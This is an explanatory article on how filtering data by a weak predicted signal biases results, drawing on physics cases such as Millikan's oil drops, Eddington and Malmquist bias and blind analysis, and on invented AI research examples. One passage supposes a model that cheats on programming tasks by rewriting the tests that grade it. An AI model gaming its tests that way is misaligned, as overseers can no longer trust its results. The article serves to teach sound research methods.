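# Filtering data by a predicted signal too weak to measure well: bias, checks and corrections in physics and AI research

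## What it means to filter by a predicted signal

Filtering by a predicted signal means keeping only the observations where a theory says an effect should be, or where the effect seems to appear. The rule that decides which observations to keep is called a filter, or a cut in physics. Astronomers, particle physicists and structural biologists filter data this way, as do researchers who search the records of AI systems for a particular behaviour. When the effect is no larger than the instrument's error, a filter can select noise that happens to match the prediction, and the filtered data can then appear to support the prediction even if the prediction is false.

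In a hypothetical experiment, a theory predicts that a metal sample gains half a gram when heated. The experimenter's measurements of the gain scatter around the true value with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 gram. She repeats the experiment many times and finds that about half the measurements show a gain and half a loss. The theory rules out a loss, so she attributes the losses to bad weighings, discards them and averages the gains. If the true gain is zero, that average is still about 0.8 grams, so she seems to confirm the theory even though she hasn't invented or altered any reading.

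### Random error, detection limit and resolution

Random error is only one of the limits on her balance, and it is easy to confuse with two others. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably between repeats. It generally averages out to zero over many repeats, so repeating the measurement reduces it. The mean of 100 weighings has an error of 0.1 grams, small enough to show a gain of half a gram clearly. But this works only if she keeps the readings that show a loss, because readings that are too low offset those that are too high.

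JCGM's *4.18 detection limit* defines a detection limit as the value for which an experimenter wrongly reports absence with probability β, given a probability α of wrongly reporting presence. The usual default for both is 0.05. To hold false alarms to 5%, she may report a gain only if a weighing shows more than about 1.6 grams. For her to catch a real gain 95% of the time under that rule, it has to be about 3.3 grams, more than six times the half gram the theory predicts. A single weighing therefore can't reliably detect the predicted gain, but the mean of 44 weighings can, provided she keeps all 44.

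JCGM's *4.14 resolution* defines resolution, which is a separate property, as the smallest change in the quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading. Suppose one theory predicts a gain of 0.2 grams and another a gain of 0.4. A very steady balance that displays only whole grams will show zero in both cases, even in a thousand repeats, so neither averaging nor filtering can separate the two theories. A noisier balance does better here because its random error moves the display between neighbouring whole numbers, and the average recovers the fraction. The same entry notes that resolution can depend on noise. When noise limits an instrument, σ is the natural unit for the smallest difference it can reliably detect.

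Real measurements can be as close to the limit as the invented one. Under modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), gravity at very low accelerations is stronger than Newton's law predicts, which would remove much of the need for dark matter. This can be tested with pairs of stars that orbit each other thousands of astronomical units apart (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). According to *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (Cookson, Banik and colleagues, 2026), MOND makes the widest pairs orbit about 20% faster than Newton's law does. For a pair with 1.4 times the Sun's mass, 10,000 units apart, that is an increase of roughly 37 metres per second across the sky. The typical error on that velocity is 35 metres per second, based on figures in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae and Yoon, 2026),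 so the signal and the error are about equal for one pair.

### Three kinds of filter

A filter's effect on data like these depends on which quantities it uses. A prediction-only filter uses the predicted signal but not the measured one. Cookson and colleagues sort their pairs by separation, in units of the MOND radius, the distance at which a star's Newtonian pull drops to the acceleration where MOND takes over. For the Sun this is about 7,000 astronomical units. They then compare the typical velocity of wide and close pairs, each scaled by the Newtonian value for its mass and separation. A rise of about 20% would favour MOND, and a flat trend would favour Newtonian gravity. Because the sorting doesn't use velocity, either result is possible.

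A measured-signal filter keeps observations whose measured signal is large, or large relative to its error. The experimenter with the balance used one, and so does every telescope survey that lists only sources above some brightness. KIPAC's *Notes*, course material on selection effects from an astrophysics institute at Stanford, explain that faint sources usually outnumber bright ones, so symmetric noise lifts more faint sources over the threshold than it drops bright ones below it. The survey then contains too many apparently bright objects, an effect astronomers call Eddington bias.

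An agreement filter keeps observations close to the prediction, and it can produce an apparent effect where none exists, as well as exaggerate a real one. Suppose the experimenter predicts a gain of half a gram and keeps only readings within half a gram of that, between 0 and 1. With no true gain, the kept readings average 0.46 grams, close to the prediction. If the predicted change were a loss of half a gram, the same rule applied to the same data would give an average of about −0.46 grams.

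Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) produced the same effect with images in *Structure from Noise*. Structural biologists photograph frozen molecules with an electron microscope, and the pictures are so noisy that software has to find the molecules in them. One common method compares each patch of the picture with a template, which is a predicted pattern, and keeps the patch if their correlation exceeds a threshold T. They ran this method on 1,000 images of pure noise, using 20 views of a known molecule as templates, and extracted 200,000 patches. When standard software sorted the patches into groups and averaged each group, the averages closely resembled the templates, both when the templates showed a malaria parasite's ribosome and when they showed an enzyme.

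All three filters occur in AI research, and two invented studies illustrate them. In the first, a laboratory suspects that its model cheats on programming tasks by rewriting the tests that grade it. The evidence is a set of transcripts, each the full record of one run on one task. If the researchers keep the runs in which the model had permission to edit the test files, they are using a prediction-only filter, because the theory predicts cheating in those runs and the permissions are a fact about the task. If a second model scores every transcript for signs of cheating and the researchers keep those above 8 out of 10, they are using a measured-signal filter. If they write an example of the cheating they expect and keep the transcripts that most resemble it, they are using an agreement filter. They will then find that the model cheats in the way they expected, because the filter removed transcripts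 that showed other kinds of cheating.

The second study concerns a neural network's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one word or fragment of text, and researchers often propose that a certain direction among these vectors represents a concept, such as falsehood. Prediction-only filtering keeps the activations recorded at the end of statements that an encyclopaedia contradicts. Measured-signal filtering keeps the activations with the largest components along the proposed direction. Agreement filtering keeps those that make a small angle with that direction. If researchers then average the activations kept by agreement, the average will point along the direction even if the vectors are random, for the same reason that the noise patches produced ribosomes.

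The last two filters can overlap. A noise patch that correlates strongly with a template has, in one sense, a large measured signal. In practice, the distinction depends on the claim made from the filtered data. A measured-signal filter distorts claims about how strong or common something is, while an agreement filter distorts claims about what it looks like.

### Tuned filters

Any filter becomes a tuned filter when someone chooses its threshold by looking at the result. The experimenter's average of 0.8 grams was rather more than the theory predicted. She might reason that a small loss is well within the error of the balance, and relax her rule to keep every reading above −0.5 grams. With no true gain, the average is now 0.51 grams. The new rule is easier to defend than the old one and the average matches the theory almost perfectly, but the match comes entirely from her choice of threshold.

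Tuning also biases a prediction-only filter, which is otherwise the safest of the three. The separation of two stars on the sky does not depend on the errors in their measured velocities. But if an astronomer tries boundaries at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 astronomical units and publishes the one with the largest difference in velocity between close and wide pairs, the boundary depends on the velocities, including their noise. An agreement filter has the same problem when a researcher tries several templates, or several layers of a network, and reports the one with the cleanest average.

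Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes it as dividing or reducing a dataset by a retrospective criterion that bears on the statistical outcome. Researchers can do this without bad faith. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early paper that openly reports choosing its time windows after inspecting the difference between the recorded waves. More often, according to the catalogue paper, researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. Physicists have the same worry about cuts. Joseph Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected gravity waves, and critics suspected him of varying his threshold to maximise his signal.

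### Good reasons to discard data

Discarding some data is legitimate. Franklin (1998), in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*, a history of how physicists select data, starts from the observation that experimenters never use all of their data. The most obvious reason is faulty apparatus, such as a balance with a cracked pan or a test environment that failed to start. An experimenter can see a cracked pan whatever the reading, so the decision to discard the reading need not depend on its value. The experimenter in the invented case had no evidence against her losses except that they were losses.

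The second reason is background, meaning other events that hide or imitate the signal. Franklin describes a 1967 experiment in which Bowen and colleagues set out to measure how often a kaon, a short-lived particle, decays into a positron and a neutrino. Theory predicted 1.6 such decays in every 100,000, and much more common decays hid them. The positron from this decay has a momentum of 246.9 MeV/c. The background particle closest to it in momentum, a muon from another decay, has 235.6 MeV/c. The group therefore accepted only particles between 242 and 252 MeV/c, a window centred on the predicted value.

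The filter was sound, even though it looks like an agreement filter. The group reported a number of decays, not a momentum, so the choice of window did not determine the result. The competing theories agreed on the particle masses, which set the window's position, but disagreed about how many positrons would fall inside it, and one of them predicted vastly more. The group had also calculated beforehand that events mimicking the signal would amount to about 15% of the expected signal, and it corrected the final count for background. The result held when the group varied its other cuts within reasonable limits. About six events remained, which gave a share of 2.1 in 100,000. This agreed with theory, though the uncertainty was nearly as large as the share itself.

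Limited reading time is another reason to filter. If an evaluation produces 50,000 transcripts and a careful reader needs ten minutes for each, reading them all takes more than 8,000 hours, so some filter is unavoidable. But limited time only justifies reading fewer transcripts, and a random thousand take no longer to read than the thousand most suspicious. The most suspicious thousand are better for finding examples of a rare behaviour, but poor for estimating how often it occurs.

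### Questions to ask of any filter

A description of a filter should list every quantity in its rule, including those inside a formula. One quality cut in the dispute over star pairs removes any pair whose scaled velocity has too large an error. The velocity error counts for more in wide pairs, because astronomers divide it by an orbital speed that falls with the distance between the stars. A second term in the error, from the uncertain masses, grows with the scaled velocity, so near the limit the cut removes the faster pairs first. Chae and Yoon, who defend the MOND reading of the data, tried the cut on simulated pairs that obey Newton. Before the cut, the median scaled velocity was flat with distance, as it should be. After it, with typical errors of 35 metres per second, the median sloped downward. With errors of 20 metres per second, the cut removed few pairs and did not cause this slope.

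Filtering can bias a result when the quantity used to filter shares measurement error with that result. *Ten common statistical mistakes* gives an example in which researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation, see no overall change, and then split the neurons by their earlier activity. The quiet neurons now seem to speed up. A neuron that looked quiet partly by chance will tend to look more active next time, and the same low reading that put it in the quiet group also lowered the baseline for measuring its increase. Sorting by a separate recording would avoid this shared error. A shared error can also be too small to matter. The estimated mass of a star pair enters both its MOND radius and its scaled velocity, but a mass that is 7% too high shifts each by only about 3%, against a predicted effect of 20%. Some selection is unrelated to the result and does not bias it, as KIPAC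 points out for galaxy clusters that are missing because the telescope never observed their part of the sky.

A limit that comes from theory and predates the analysis is much easier to trust than the same number chosen afterwards. Cookson and colleagues discard pairs of stars with a scaled velocity above 2.5, which is a limit on the quantity they are testing. Bound pairs cannot exceed about 1.4 under Newton or about 1.7 under MOND, and a calculation that two of the co-authors published in 2018 put the ceiling for a wider class of theories near 2.5. Most faster pairs are probably unbound stars passing each other. But the result depends on the limit, since by their account an apparent MOND signal is present with a limit of 5 and disappears with a limit of 2.5. Franklin treats such sensitivity as a sign of a possible artefact, not as proof of one.

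Sometimes nobody ever had the missing data. KIPAC distinguishes censoring, where astronomers know a source exists but lack the measurement, from truncation, where they don't know how many sources are missing. With evaluation logs and recorded activations, the rejected items are usually still on disk, so someone can count them and read a sample. The losses are also still in the experimenter's notebook, and if she plots every weighing, she will see a single cluster of readings centred on zero.

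## How to calculate the bias before filtering

The experimenter with the balance could have predicted her average of 0.8 grams before she weighed anything, using the true signal, the instrument's error and the threshold. She doesn't know the true signal, but she can do the calculation twice, once assuming no gain and once assuming the half gram the theory predicts. If the two averages are nearly the same, the filtered data can't test the theory.

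### Filters that keep large readings

Write each reading as y = s + e, where s is the true signal and e is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The filter keeps a reading if y exceeds the threshold T. For a fixed s, this happens exactly when the error exceeds T − s, which in units of σ is

a = (T − s)/σ

The filter therefore selects errors. To find the average surviving error, add up all errors above a, each weighted by its probability, and divide by the probability of landing above a. The normal curve φ makes the sum easy. Its slope at any point z is −zφ(z), so adding up zφ(z) from a upwards gives φ(a), the height of the curve at the threshold. Dividing by the area of the tail gives

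λ(a) = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where Φ(a) is the share of the curve below a. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. The average surviving reading is then s + σλ(a).

On the balance, T was 0 and σ was 1 gram. With no gain, a is 0 and λ is 0.80, which is the average she found. With a true gain of half a gram the average would have been 1.01 grams, so her filter exaggerates the gain even when the theory is right. A higher threshold does more damage. With σ = 1 and T = 2, the formula gives:

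| True signal | Share that passes | Average surviving reading | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.004 |

The average for a signal of 5 is almost unbiased because the filter hardly ever rejects a reading. But a signal of 0.5 and no signal give nearly the same average after filtering, since in both cases the surviving readings cluster just above the threshold. Without filtering, she needs 16 readings to separate 0.5 from zero by two standard errors. After filtering, she needs about 107 surviving readings, and if there is no signal, she has to take about 4,700 readings to get that many. The share of readings that pass is about three times as large with a signal of 0.5 as with none, so the number of rejected readings can help her distinguish the two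 cases when the filtered average barely differs.

The measurements that pass the filter also look more precise than they are. With no signal, their standard deviation is 0.34, about a third of the instrument's real error. The same effect occurs with distributions other than the normal. Greene's standard econometrics textbook gives an example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Discarding those below 1/3 raises the mean from 1/2 to 2/3 and reduces the variance from 1/12 to 1/27.

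Raising the threshold keeps out more noise but makes the exaggeration worse. For a true signal of 0.5, the readings that pass average 1.64 with a threshold of 1, 2.44 with a threshold of 2 and 3.32 with a threshold of 3. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in general that the bias grows with the error and the threshold and falls as the true effect grows. Their proof covers a filter that keeps large readings of either sign, as a journal does when it prefers statistically significant results. They warn that proposals to demand stronger significance may therefore backfire.

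With a two-sided threshold of 2 and a true signal of 0.5, the survivors have an average size of 2.43, and about one in twelve has the wrong sign. The interval y ± 2σ normally contains the true value about 95% of the time, but for these survivors it does so only 60% of the time. Van Zwet and Cator show that, after filtering, such intervals contain the true value less often than normal whenever the true signal is smaller than the threshold.

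Real studies are often in this range. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a clinical trial of median power that reaches significance can be expected to overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9. The two-sided formula gives that factor when the true effect is about 0.85 standard errors, which is close to the signal-to-error ratio of a single star pair in the test of MOND.

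### Filters that keep readings near the prediction

An agreement filter has a limit on each side. If it keeps readings between L and U, the average surviving reading is

s + σ × [φ(α) − φ(β)] / [Φ(β) − Φ(α)]

where α = (L − s)/σ and β = (U − s)/σ. Suppose the theory predicts a signal of 1, the truth is 0, σ is 1 and the researcher keeps readings from 0 to 2. The heights of the curve at the two limits are 0.399 and 0.054, and the area between them is 0.477, so the average is 0.72. Most of the predicted signal has appeared from nothing.

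If the theory is right, the same window gives an average of exactly 1. If the true signal is −1, as strong as predicted but in the opposite direction, the average is still 0.51. A true signal of 3 gives 1.49. The filter therefore compresses a four-unit range of true signals into a range of averages about one unit wide, centred on the prediction.

A researcher who wants to be strict might narrow the window. For a window much narrower than σ, which keeps readings within a distance w of the prediction p, the average is approximately

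p − (p − s) × w²/(3σ²)

As w shrinks, the term containing the true value vanishes, leaving only the prediction. If the true value is 0 and the prediction is 1, keeping readings within 0.5 of the prediction gives an average of 0.92, and keeping those within 0.25 gives 0.98. The scatter shrinks with the window, so a hundred readings kept by the ±0.5 window would have an apparent standard error of about 0.03, which puts their average more than 30 standard errors above the true value.

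The share of readings inside the window still depends on the true value. For a window from 0 to 2, the share is 68% if the theory is right and 48% if the true value is 0. The 1967 kaon experiment relied on this dependence because its result was a count.

### Filters that use only the prediction

Suppose a prediction-only filter keeps an observation when the predicted value exceeds T. If the errors in the predictions are independent of the errors in the measurements, the filter takes a random sample of the measurement errors, so they still average zero. This is true for any threshold and any amount of instrument noise.

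The filter changes which population the average describes. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a gain of 1 gram for one alloy and none for another, and an experimenter has equal numbers of samples of each. If she keeps only the samples predicted to gain, their average gain is 1 gram, while the average for the whole collection is half a gram. Both averages are correct, but she can't quote the first as the typical gain of all her samples. KIPAC gives two formal conditions for ignoring selection. Whether an observation enters the data must not depend on values that could go missing, and what the analyst knows about the selection must be independent of what she wants to estimate.

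Independence fails more easily than it might seem, because predictions often rest on measurements too. Let ρ be the correlation between the error in the prediction and the error in the measurement, and suppose for now that the predictions differ only through their errors. The measurement error then has two parts. One is ρσ times the prediction's error in standard units, and the other is independent of the prediction. Selecting high predictions shifts the first part by ρσλ(a) and leaves the second alone, so the average measurement error is

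ρσλ(a)

with a now counted in standard deviations of the prediction. For a correlation of 0.3 and a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, λ is 1.53 and the shift is 0.46σ.

Economists use the same formula when they have an outcome only for people who selected themselves into the data, such as wages for people who chose to work. *Bayesian variable selection in sample selection models using spike-and-slab priors* (Iqbal, Ogundimu and Rubio, 2023) derives it together with the variance of the selected errors, which falls by a fraction ρ²λ(λ − a). In the example, the variance falls by about 7% and the standard deviation by less than 4%, so the scatter of the data gives almost no sign of a shift of nearly half the measurement error.

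The predictions usually also vary because of real differences between the objects, which reduces the shift. If the standard deviation of the errors is half that of the predictions, the correlation in the formula halves to 0.15 and the shift halves to 0.23σ.

The correlation can also be negative and hide a real effect. Suppose an experimenter has many samples of nearly equal mass, and the theory predicts a gain proportional to mass. She uses the first weighing to predict the gain, then subtracts it from the second to measure the gain. A first reading that is too high raises the predicted gain and lowers the measured one. If both weighings have equal errors, the correlation is −0.71. If the error in the gain is 1 gram, samples whose prediction is more than one standard deviation above average will show a gain that is 1.08 grams too low on average. A true gain of 0.5 grams would look like a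 loss of about 0.6 grams. Weighing each sample once more, and using that reading only for the prediction, removes the problem.

### Malmquist bias and Eddington bias

Astronomers encountered these effects early, because a telescope filters by brightness before anyone chooses a threshold. In 1914 Arthur Eddington considered the claim that red stars come in two kinds, giants and dwarfs, with a gap of 11 magnitudes between them. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of brightness on which a difference of five is a factor of 100 and smaller numbers are brighter. Astronomers had picked some of these stars because they looked bright and others because they were near. Eddington calculated whether these two selection methods could have produced the two groups, as Teerikorpi (2015) describes in *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context*.

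A star that is one magnitude more luminous is visible about 1.6 times as far away, and so in about four times the volume. If stars are spread evenly through space, it is therefore about four times as likely to enter a sample limited by apparent brightness. Weighting a normal distribution of luminosities by this factor shifts its centre by 1.382σ² magnitudes without changing its width, where σ is the real spread in luminosity and 1.382 is the natural logarithm of 3.98, the more exact value of the factor. For selection to explain a gap of 11 magnitudes, σ would have to be almost 3. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell had found an average of 1.14, which gives a shift of only about 1.8 magnitudes. Eddington concluded that selection could not explain the gap, and that giants and dwarfs were real.

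This overrepresentation of luminous objects is now called Malmquist bias, after Gunnar Malmquist, who derived a more general formula in the 1920s. *Mitigating Eddington and Malmquist Biases in Latent-Inclination Regression of the Tully-Fisher Relation* (Fu, 2025) shows that for galaxies at a single distance the bias is σλ(a). Here σ is the true spread in the galaxies' luminosities, so a perfect instrument would not remove the bias. For nearby galaxies, the brightness limit is far below the average luminosity and the bias is negligible. Where the limit equals the average, the surviving galaxies are on average 0.80σ too luminous, and where it is two standard deviations above the average, they are 2.37σ too luminous. Average luminosity therefore seems to rise with distance, and so does the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe, when astronomers infer it from luminosity.

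*Studying distant galaxies* (2017), a handbook of methods, shows the same thing in the GAMA galaxy survey. Faint galaxies make up most of the sample at a redshift of 0.05, which is relatively close, but are missing at 0.2. Anyone comparing the two distances has to drop the faint galaxies from the nearer sample too.

Eddington bias, by contrast, comes from measurement error combined with the surplus of faint objects. Fu separates the two by what the astronomer takes as known. For Malmquist bias she takes the true average as known and compares it with the average of the measurements that survived. For Eddington bias she takes a measurement as known and compares it with the average of the true values that could have produced it. That average is

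y + σ² × (slope of ln p at y)

where p is the distribution of all the readings. If readings become rarer as they get larger, the slope is negative and the true value is on average below the reading. No threshold appears in the formula, so an object can be subject to Eddington bias even in a complete survey.

In the simplest case, each bias is 1.382σ² magnitudes, where σ is the spread in luminosity for one and the measurement error for the other. Fu thinks people confuse the two because they share this formula. *Self-similar scaling and evolution in the galaxy cluster X-ray Luminosity-Temperature relation* (2011) also notes that the literature often calls either or both "Malmquist bias".

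### When weak objects outnumber strong ones

Eddington bias can be large when weak objects far outnumber strong ones. Suppose there are 10,000 objects of strength 1 and 100 of strength 3, the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter keeps readings above 3. A weak object passes only if its reading is more than two standard deviations too high, which happens 2.3% of the time, so about 228 weak objects pass. Half of the strong objects, or 50, also pass. Weak objects therefore make up 82% of the selection. The selected objects have an average reading of 3.45 and an average true strength of 1.36.

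Among objects with a reading of exactly 3, weak ones outnumber strong ones by more than 13 to 1, even though 3 is a typical reading for a strong object. Their average true strength is 1.14. Eddington's formula gives the same value, since the slope of ln p at 3 is −1.86. An object is more likely to be strong than weak only if its reading exceeds 4.3.

Raising the threshold improves the selection at a price:

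| Threshold | Weak objects that pass | Strong objects that pass | Share weak | Average reading of the strong objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 228 | 50 | 82% | 3.80 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 46% | 4.53 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 12% | 5.37 |

With a threshold of 5, most of the selected objects are strong, but the filter rejects almost all the strong ones, and the measured values of those that pass are nearly 80% too high. Measuring more precisely helps much more than raising the threshold. If the researcher measures every object four times and averages the results, the error halves. With the threshold back at 3, the filter then passes 50 strong objects and, on average, 0.3 weak ones.

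Messenger and Veitch (2012), in *Avoiding selection bias in gravitational wave astronomy*, simulated a search with the same structure. They divided a year of detector data into 525,600 one-minute trials, of which 87 contained a signal from two merging neutron stars, and kept trials whose signal-to-noise ratio passed a threshold. At a threshold of 8, they kept six trials, all of them real signals. At 4.5, they kept 37 signals and 11 noise events. Lowering the threshold to 4.3 added 3 signals and 27 noise events. A lower threshold can still improve precision if the analysis models the noise and the discarded trials, but an analysis that treats every kept trial as a signal gives wrong results.

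### Simulating a filter that has no formula

Many filters are too complicated for these formulas. An astronomer who tries four boundaries between close and wide star pairs and reports the largest difference in velocity is using one. If the four differences were independent, the largest would average 1.03σ with no real effect. But they share many of the same stars, so the real figure is lower, and the easiest way to find it is to simulate the whole procedure:

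1. Choose the true values. Do one run with no signal, one with the predicted signal and a few in between, with realistic numbers of weak and strong objects.
2. Draw one set of errors for each simulated observation, including any correlation between the errors in the prediction and the measurement.
3. Calculate from these noisy data every quantity the filter uses, and apply the filter with the same code as for the real data. If the analyst would try several thresholds, the simulation has to try them too.
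4. Analyse the survivors as if they were real, and record the result and the number that passed.
5. Repeat with new errors until the averages settle, then compare the results with and without a signal.

The most common mistake is to apply the filter to the true values at steps 2 and 3 and add noise afterwards. In the mixed population above, that would pass all 100 strong objects and no weak ones, with an average reading of 3, so the filter would seem to have no bias. Essick and Fishbach (2023), in *DAGnabbit! Ensuring Consistency between Noise and Detection in Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, found versions of this mistake in several published methods for analysing gravitational waves. A real detector records only noisy data, so the same noise that distorts a measurement also affects whether the event is detected. A simulation that ignores this leaves out distant mergers that noise lifted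 over the threshold. When the real catalogue includes such mergers, the analysis inflates the merger rate to account for them. Essick and Fishbach also show that the mistake can lead researchers to conclude that general relativity is correct when it isn't. With around a hundred events, the bias may be smaller than the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't shrink as the catalogue grows.

For the same reason, gravitational-wave researchers add simulated signals to their data and run the detection software on them. *Quick recipes for gravitational-wave selection effects* (2024) says this estimates selection bias more accurately than approximate formulas do. For a quick check, KIPAC similarly advises making mock data, analysing them lazily, and seeing whether the answer is wrong by an amount that matters.

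The simulation must produce enough readings above the threshold to estimate their average precisely. With no signal and a threshold of 2, about 228 of ten thousand simulated readings pass, and their average has a standard error of 0.022. That is a third of the gap between 2.37 and 2.44, so simulating a million readings would be safer. Running this simple case first also tests the code, because the result should match the formula.

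The assumed error distribution matters even more than the number of runs. Suppose that in the mixed population 1% of the errors come from a distribution three times as wide, as might happen if the instrument occasionally malfunctions. At a threshold of 3, the expected number of weak objects that pass rises only from 228 to about 250. At a threshold of 5, it rises from 0.3 to 9.4, and weak objects make up 79% of the selection instead of 12%.

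## How to fix the filter before seeing the result

An analyst can calculate or simulate a filter's bias only if the filter is fixed. If she adjusts it whenever the result looks odd, the simulation has to include those adjustments, which she can't predict. Physicists therefore try to settle the filter before they know the result. They write the rule down, tune it on one part of the data, hide the result while they finish the analysis, and apply the rule once to held-out data, which played no part in choosing it. Then they vary the threshold and report every outcome.

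### Writing the rule down

Besides the threshold, the rule should state which faults disqualify an observation, how to calculate the result and when to stop looking for errors. Robert Millikan seems to have had no such rule when he measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they fell through air and rose in an electric field. In 1913 he published results for 58 drops and wrote that these were all he had observed over 60 consecutive days. Franklin counted 107 drops in Millikan's notebooks between 13 February 1912, when the published data begin, and 16 April.

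Most of the 49 missing drops have an innocent explanation. Millikan never calculated a charge for 22 of them, probably because he already had enough data. Twelve were too small for his air resistance formula to be reliable. The apparatus failed for two, five had too few measurements, one gave a very strange charge, and two have no apparent explanation. Millikan calculated charges for the last five but left them out, apparently only because they disagreed with the value he expected.

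Daniel Siegel wrote in 1979 that Millikan was "choosing data according to his presuppositions" and then using the data to support them. Franklin disagrees. Millikan based his final value on 23 drops, and adding back the five excluded drops leaves the value unchanged but increases the statistical error. Franklin also recalculated the charge from 83 drops, including 25 that Millikan never published, and got 4.780 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, compared with 4.773 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the 23.

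This shows that leaving out the drops changed the value little, but Siegel objected to the procedure, and Franklin himself says Millikan was not justified in rejecting drops whose values he already knew. The stated error matters too, since other physicists use it to judge whether a new measurement disagrees with the old one. Millikan had also left out individual timings for 30 of the published drops. When Franklin used all the timings, the statistical error for the 23 drops was 0.004, twice what Millikan's own calculations give.

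The drop with the strange charge implied a unit of charge only about 0.6 times the usual one, which would have been awkward for a different claim, Millikan's argument that charge comes in whole units. Much later, Franklin and William Fairbank Jr. found that the apparatus was unreliable for drops carrying more than about 30 units, and this one carried more than 50. Millikan didn't know he needed a limit, but a written limit of 30 units would have excluded the drop whatever its result.

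Deciding when to stop looking for errors can bias a result even if nobody discards any data. BenZvi's lecture slides, *Measurement and Bias*, give an example from 1915, when Einstein and de Haas measured a number that relates the magnetism of iron to the rotation of its electrons. They found 1.02 ± 0.10, which agreed with the value of 1 predicted by the theory of the time, but the correct value is about 2. BenZvi suspects that they kept correcting for errors until the result matched the theory, and then stopped. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same habit among particle physicists, who look for a bug when a result disagrees with theory, usually find one, and stop looking once the result agrees. BenZvi's remedy is to decide beforehand which checks a surprising result would prompt, then carry them out whatever the result.

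### Tuning on one part of the data

A good threshold is hard to choose without seeing any data, because the background is rarely known well enough. One solution is to choose it on part of the data and test it on the rest. The nuclear physics group EPOS II used this method to check a claimed discovery from the 1980s. Several experiments that collided uranium with other heavy nuclei had reported electron-positron pairs whose combined energy clustered at a few values, as if an unknown particle had decayed into them. EPOS II collected 10 to 25 times as much data as its predecessor and found no such clusters.

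To see how the earlier discoveries might have arisen, the group randomly assigned each electron-positron pair to one of two halves of the data. In the first half, they tried different cuts on the particles' flight times and on the difference in energy between electron and positron. This turned a bump of two standard deviations at 655 keV into one of about five, similar in width and strength to the earlier discoveries. The same cuts produced no bump in the other half.

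A fluctuation of five standard deviations should happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tries, but that figure assumes a single filter chosen in advance. As Franklin says, showing that cuts can produce an effect doesn't prove that they produced the original one. The much larger dataset was the stronger evidence. Some of the filtering may have happened before any analysis. A member of the original group recalled that they would stop and change the beam energy or the target if the energies looked smooth, but keep running if a bump began to appear. Splitting those data at random would not reveal this bias, because both halves would contain data from the same favourable runs.

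The second half also loses its value if researchers keep going back to it. Franklin quotes a textbook by Byron Roe, whose colleagues had tuned their cuts until they saw an unexpected particle. It vanished in the second half of their data, but they then saw another with slightly different cuts. Roe advises researchers to claim less significance the more often they have checked the second half.

Tuning the filter on half the data and measuring with the other half increases the statistical error of the final result by 41%, so many groups tune on a smaller part. *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021), a proposal for an experiment, describes tuning on a small fraction and then applying the cuts unchanged to the full dataset. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) is stricter and requires a fully blind analysis to leave out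 the data used for tuning. Leaving it out seems worth the slightly larger statistical error. If an analyst tries four independent filters on a tenth of the data, picks the one with the largest effect and includes that tenth in the final average, the result will be too high by about a third of its standard error. Leaving that tenth out increases the standard error by only 5%.

### Hiding the result

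Even with a well-tuned filter, researchers still have many decisions to make, such as how to estimate the background and which corrections to apply. In a blind analysis, they make these decisions without knowing the result. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) reports that the practice became widespread in the field over the preceding decade.

The most restrictive method conceals the region where the signal should appear. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, describes how the BABAR experiment did this when it searched for a rare decay of the B meson. Real decays should have close to the right mass and the right energy, so the team drew a box around that point on a plot of the two quantities and removed everything inside it from their data and plots. They then estimated the background from the events around the box and the signal from simulations. Harrison recommends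 choosing cuts that maximise a quantity such as

S / √(S + B)

where S and B are the expected numbers of signal and background events. This is the expected significance of the result, so the analyst can maximise it without knowing the real count. After a review by colleagues, the team opened the box and counted the events.

The box should be larger than the final signal region. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that this leaves room to set the final limits without bias. It also keeps measurement error from placing real signal events outside the box, where researchers would see them. The method works only if the researchers know where the signal should be and if the background inside the box resembles the background around it. The result can also be ambiguous. BenZvi mentions a dark matter search in which researchers opened the box and found three candidates, with a 5.4% chance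 that background had produced them.

Secret offsets suit measurements in which researchers need to see all their data. UBC's physics lecture *Blind Analyses* gives an early example. In 1932 Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which earlier experiments had given conflicting values. He asked his machinist to build part of the apparatus at an angle close to 340 degrees and not tell him the exact figure. He finished the analysis using the approximate angle, and only then measured the real one and put it into the formula.

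Modern experiments hide the number in software. The KTeV experiment measured a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of kaons. According to *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014), its fitting program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + c

where a random number generator had chosen both the sign and c. The offset c concealed whether the result agreed with theory. The secret sign concealed whether a change in the analysis had moved the result up or down. Harrison adds that two teams analysed the data in parallel with different secret numbers. When both had finished, they switched to the same numbers and compared their results while still blind. They announced the true value a week after revealing it and changed nothing in between.

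The offset has to apply to plots as well, because a plot without it can reveal the result. This method doesn't suit a test of whether an effect exists, since the analyst can't tell whether a value differs from zero while the offset is hidden.

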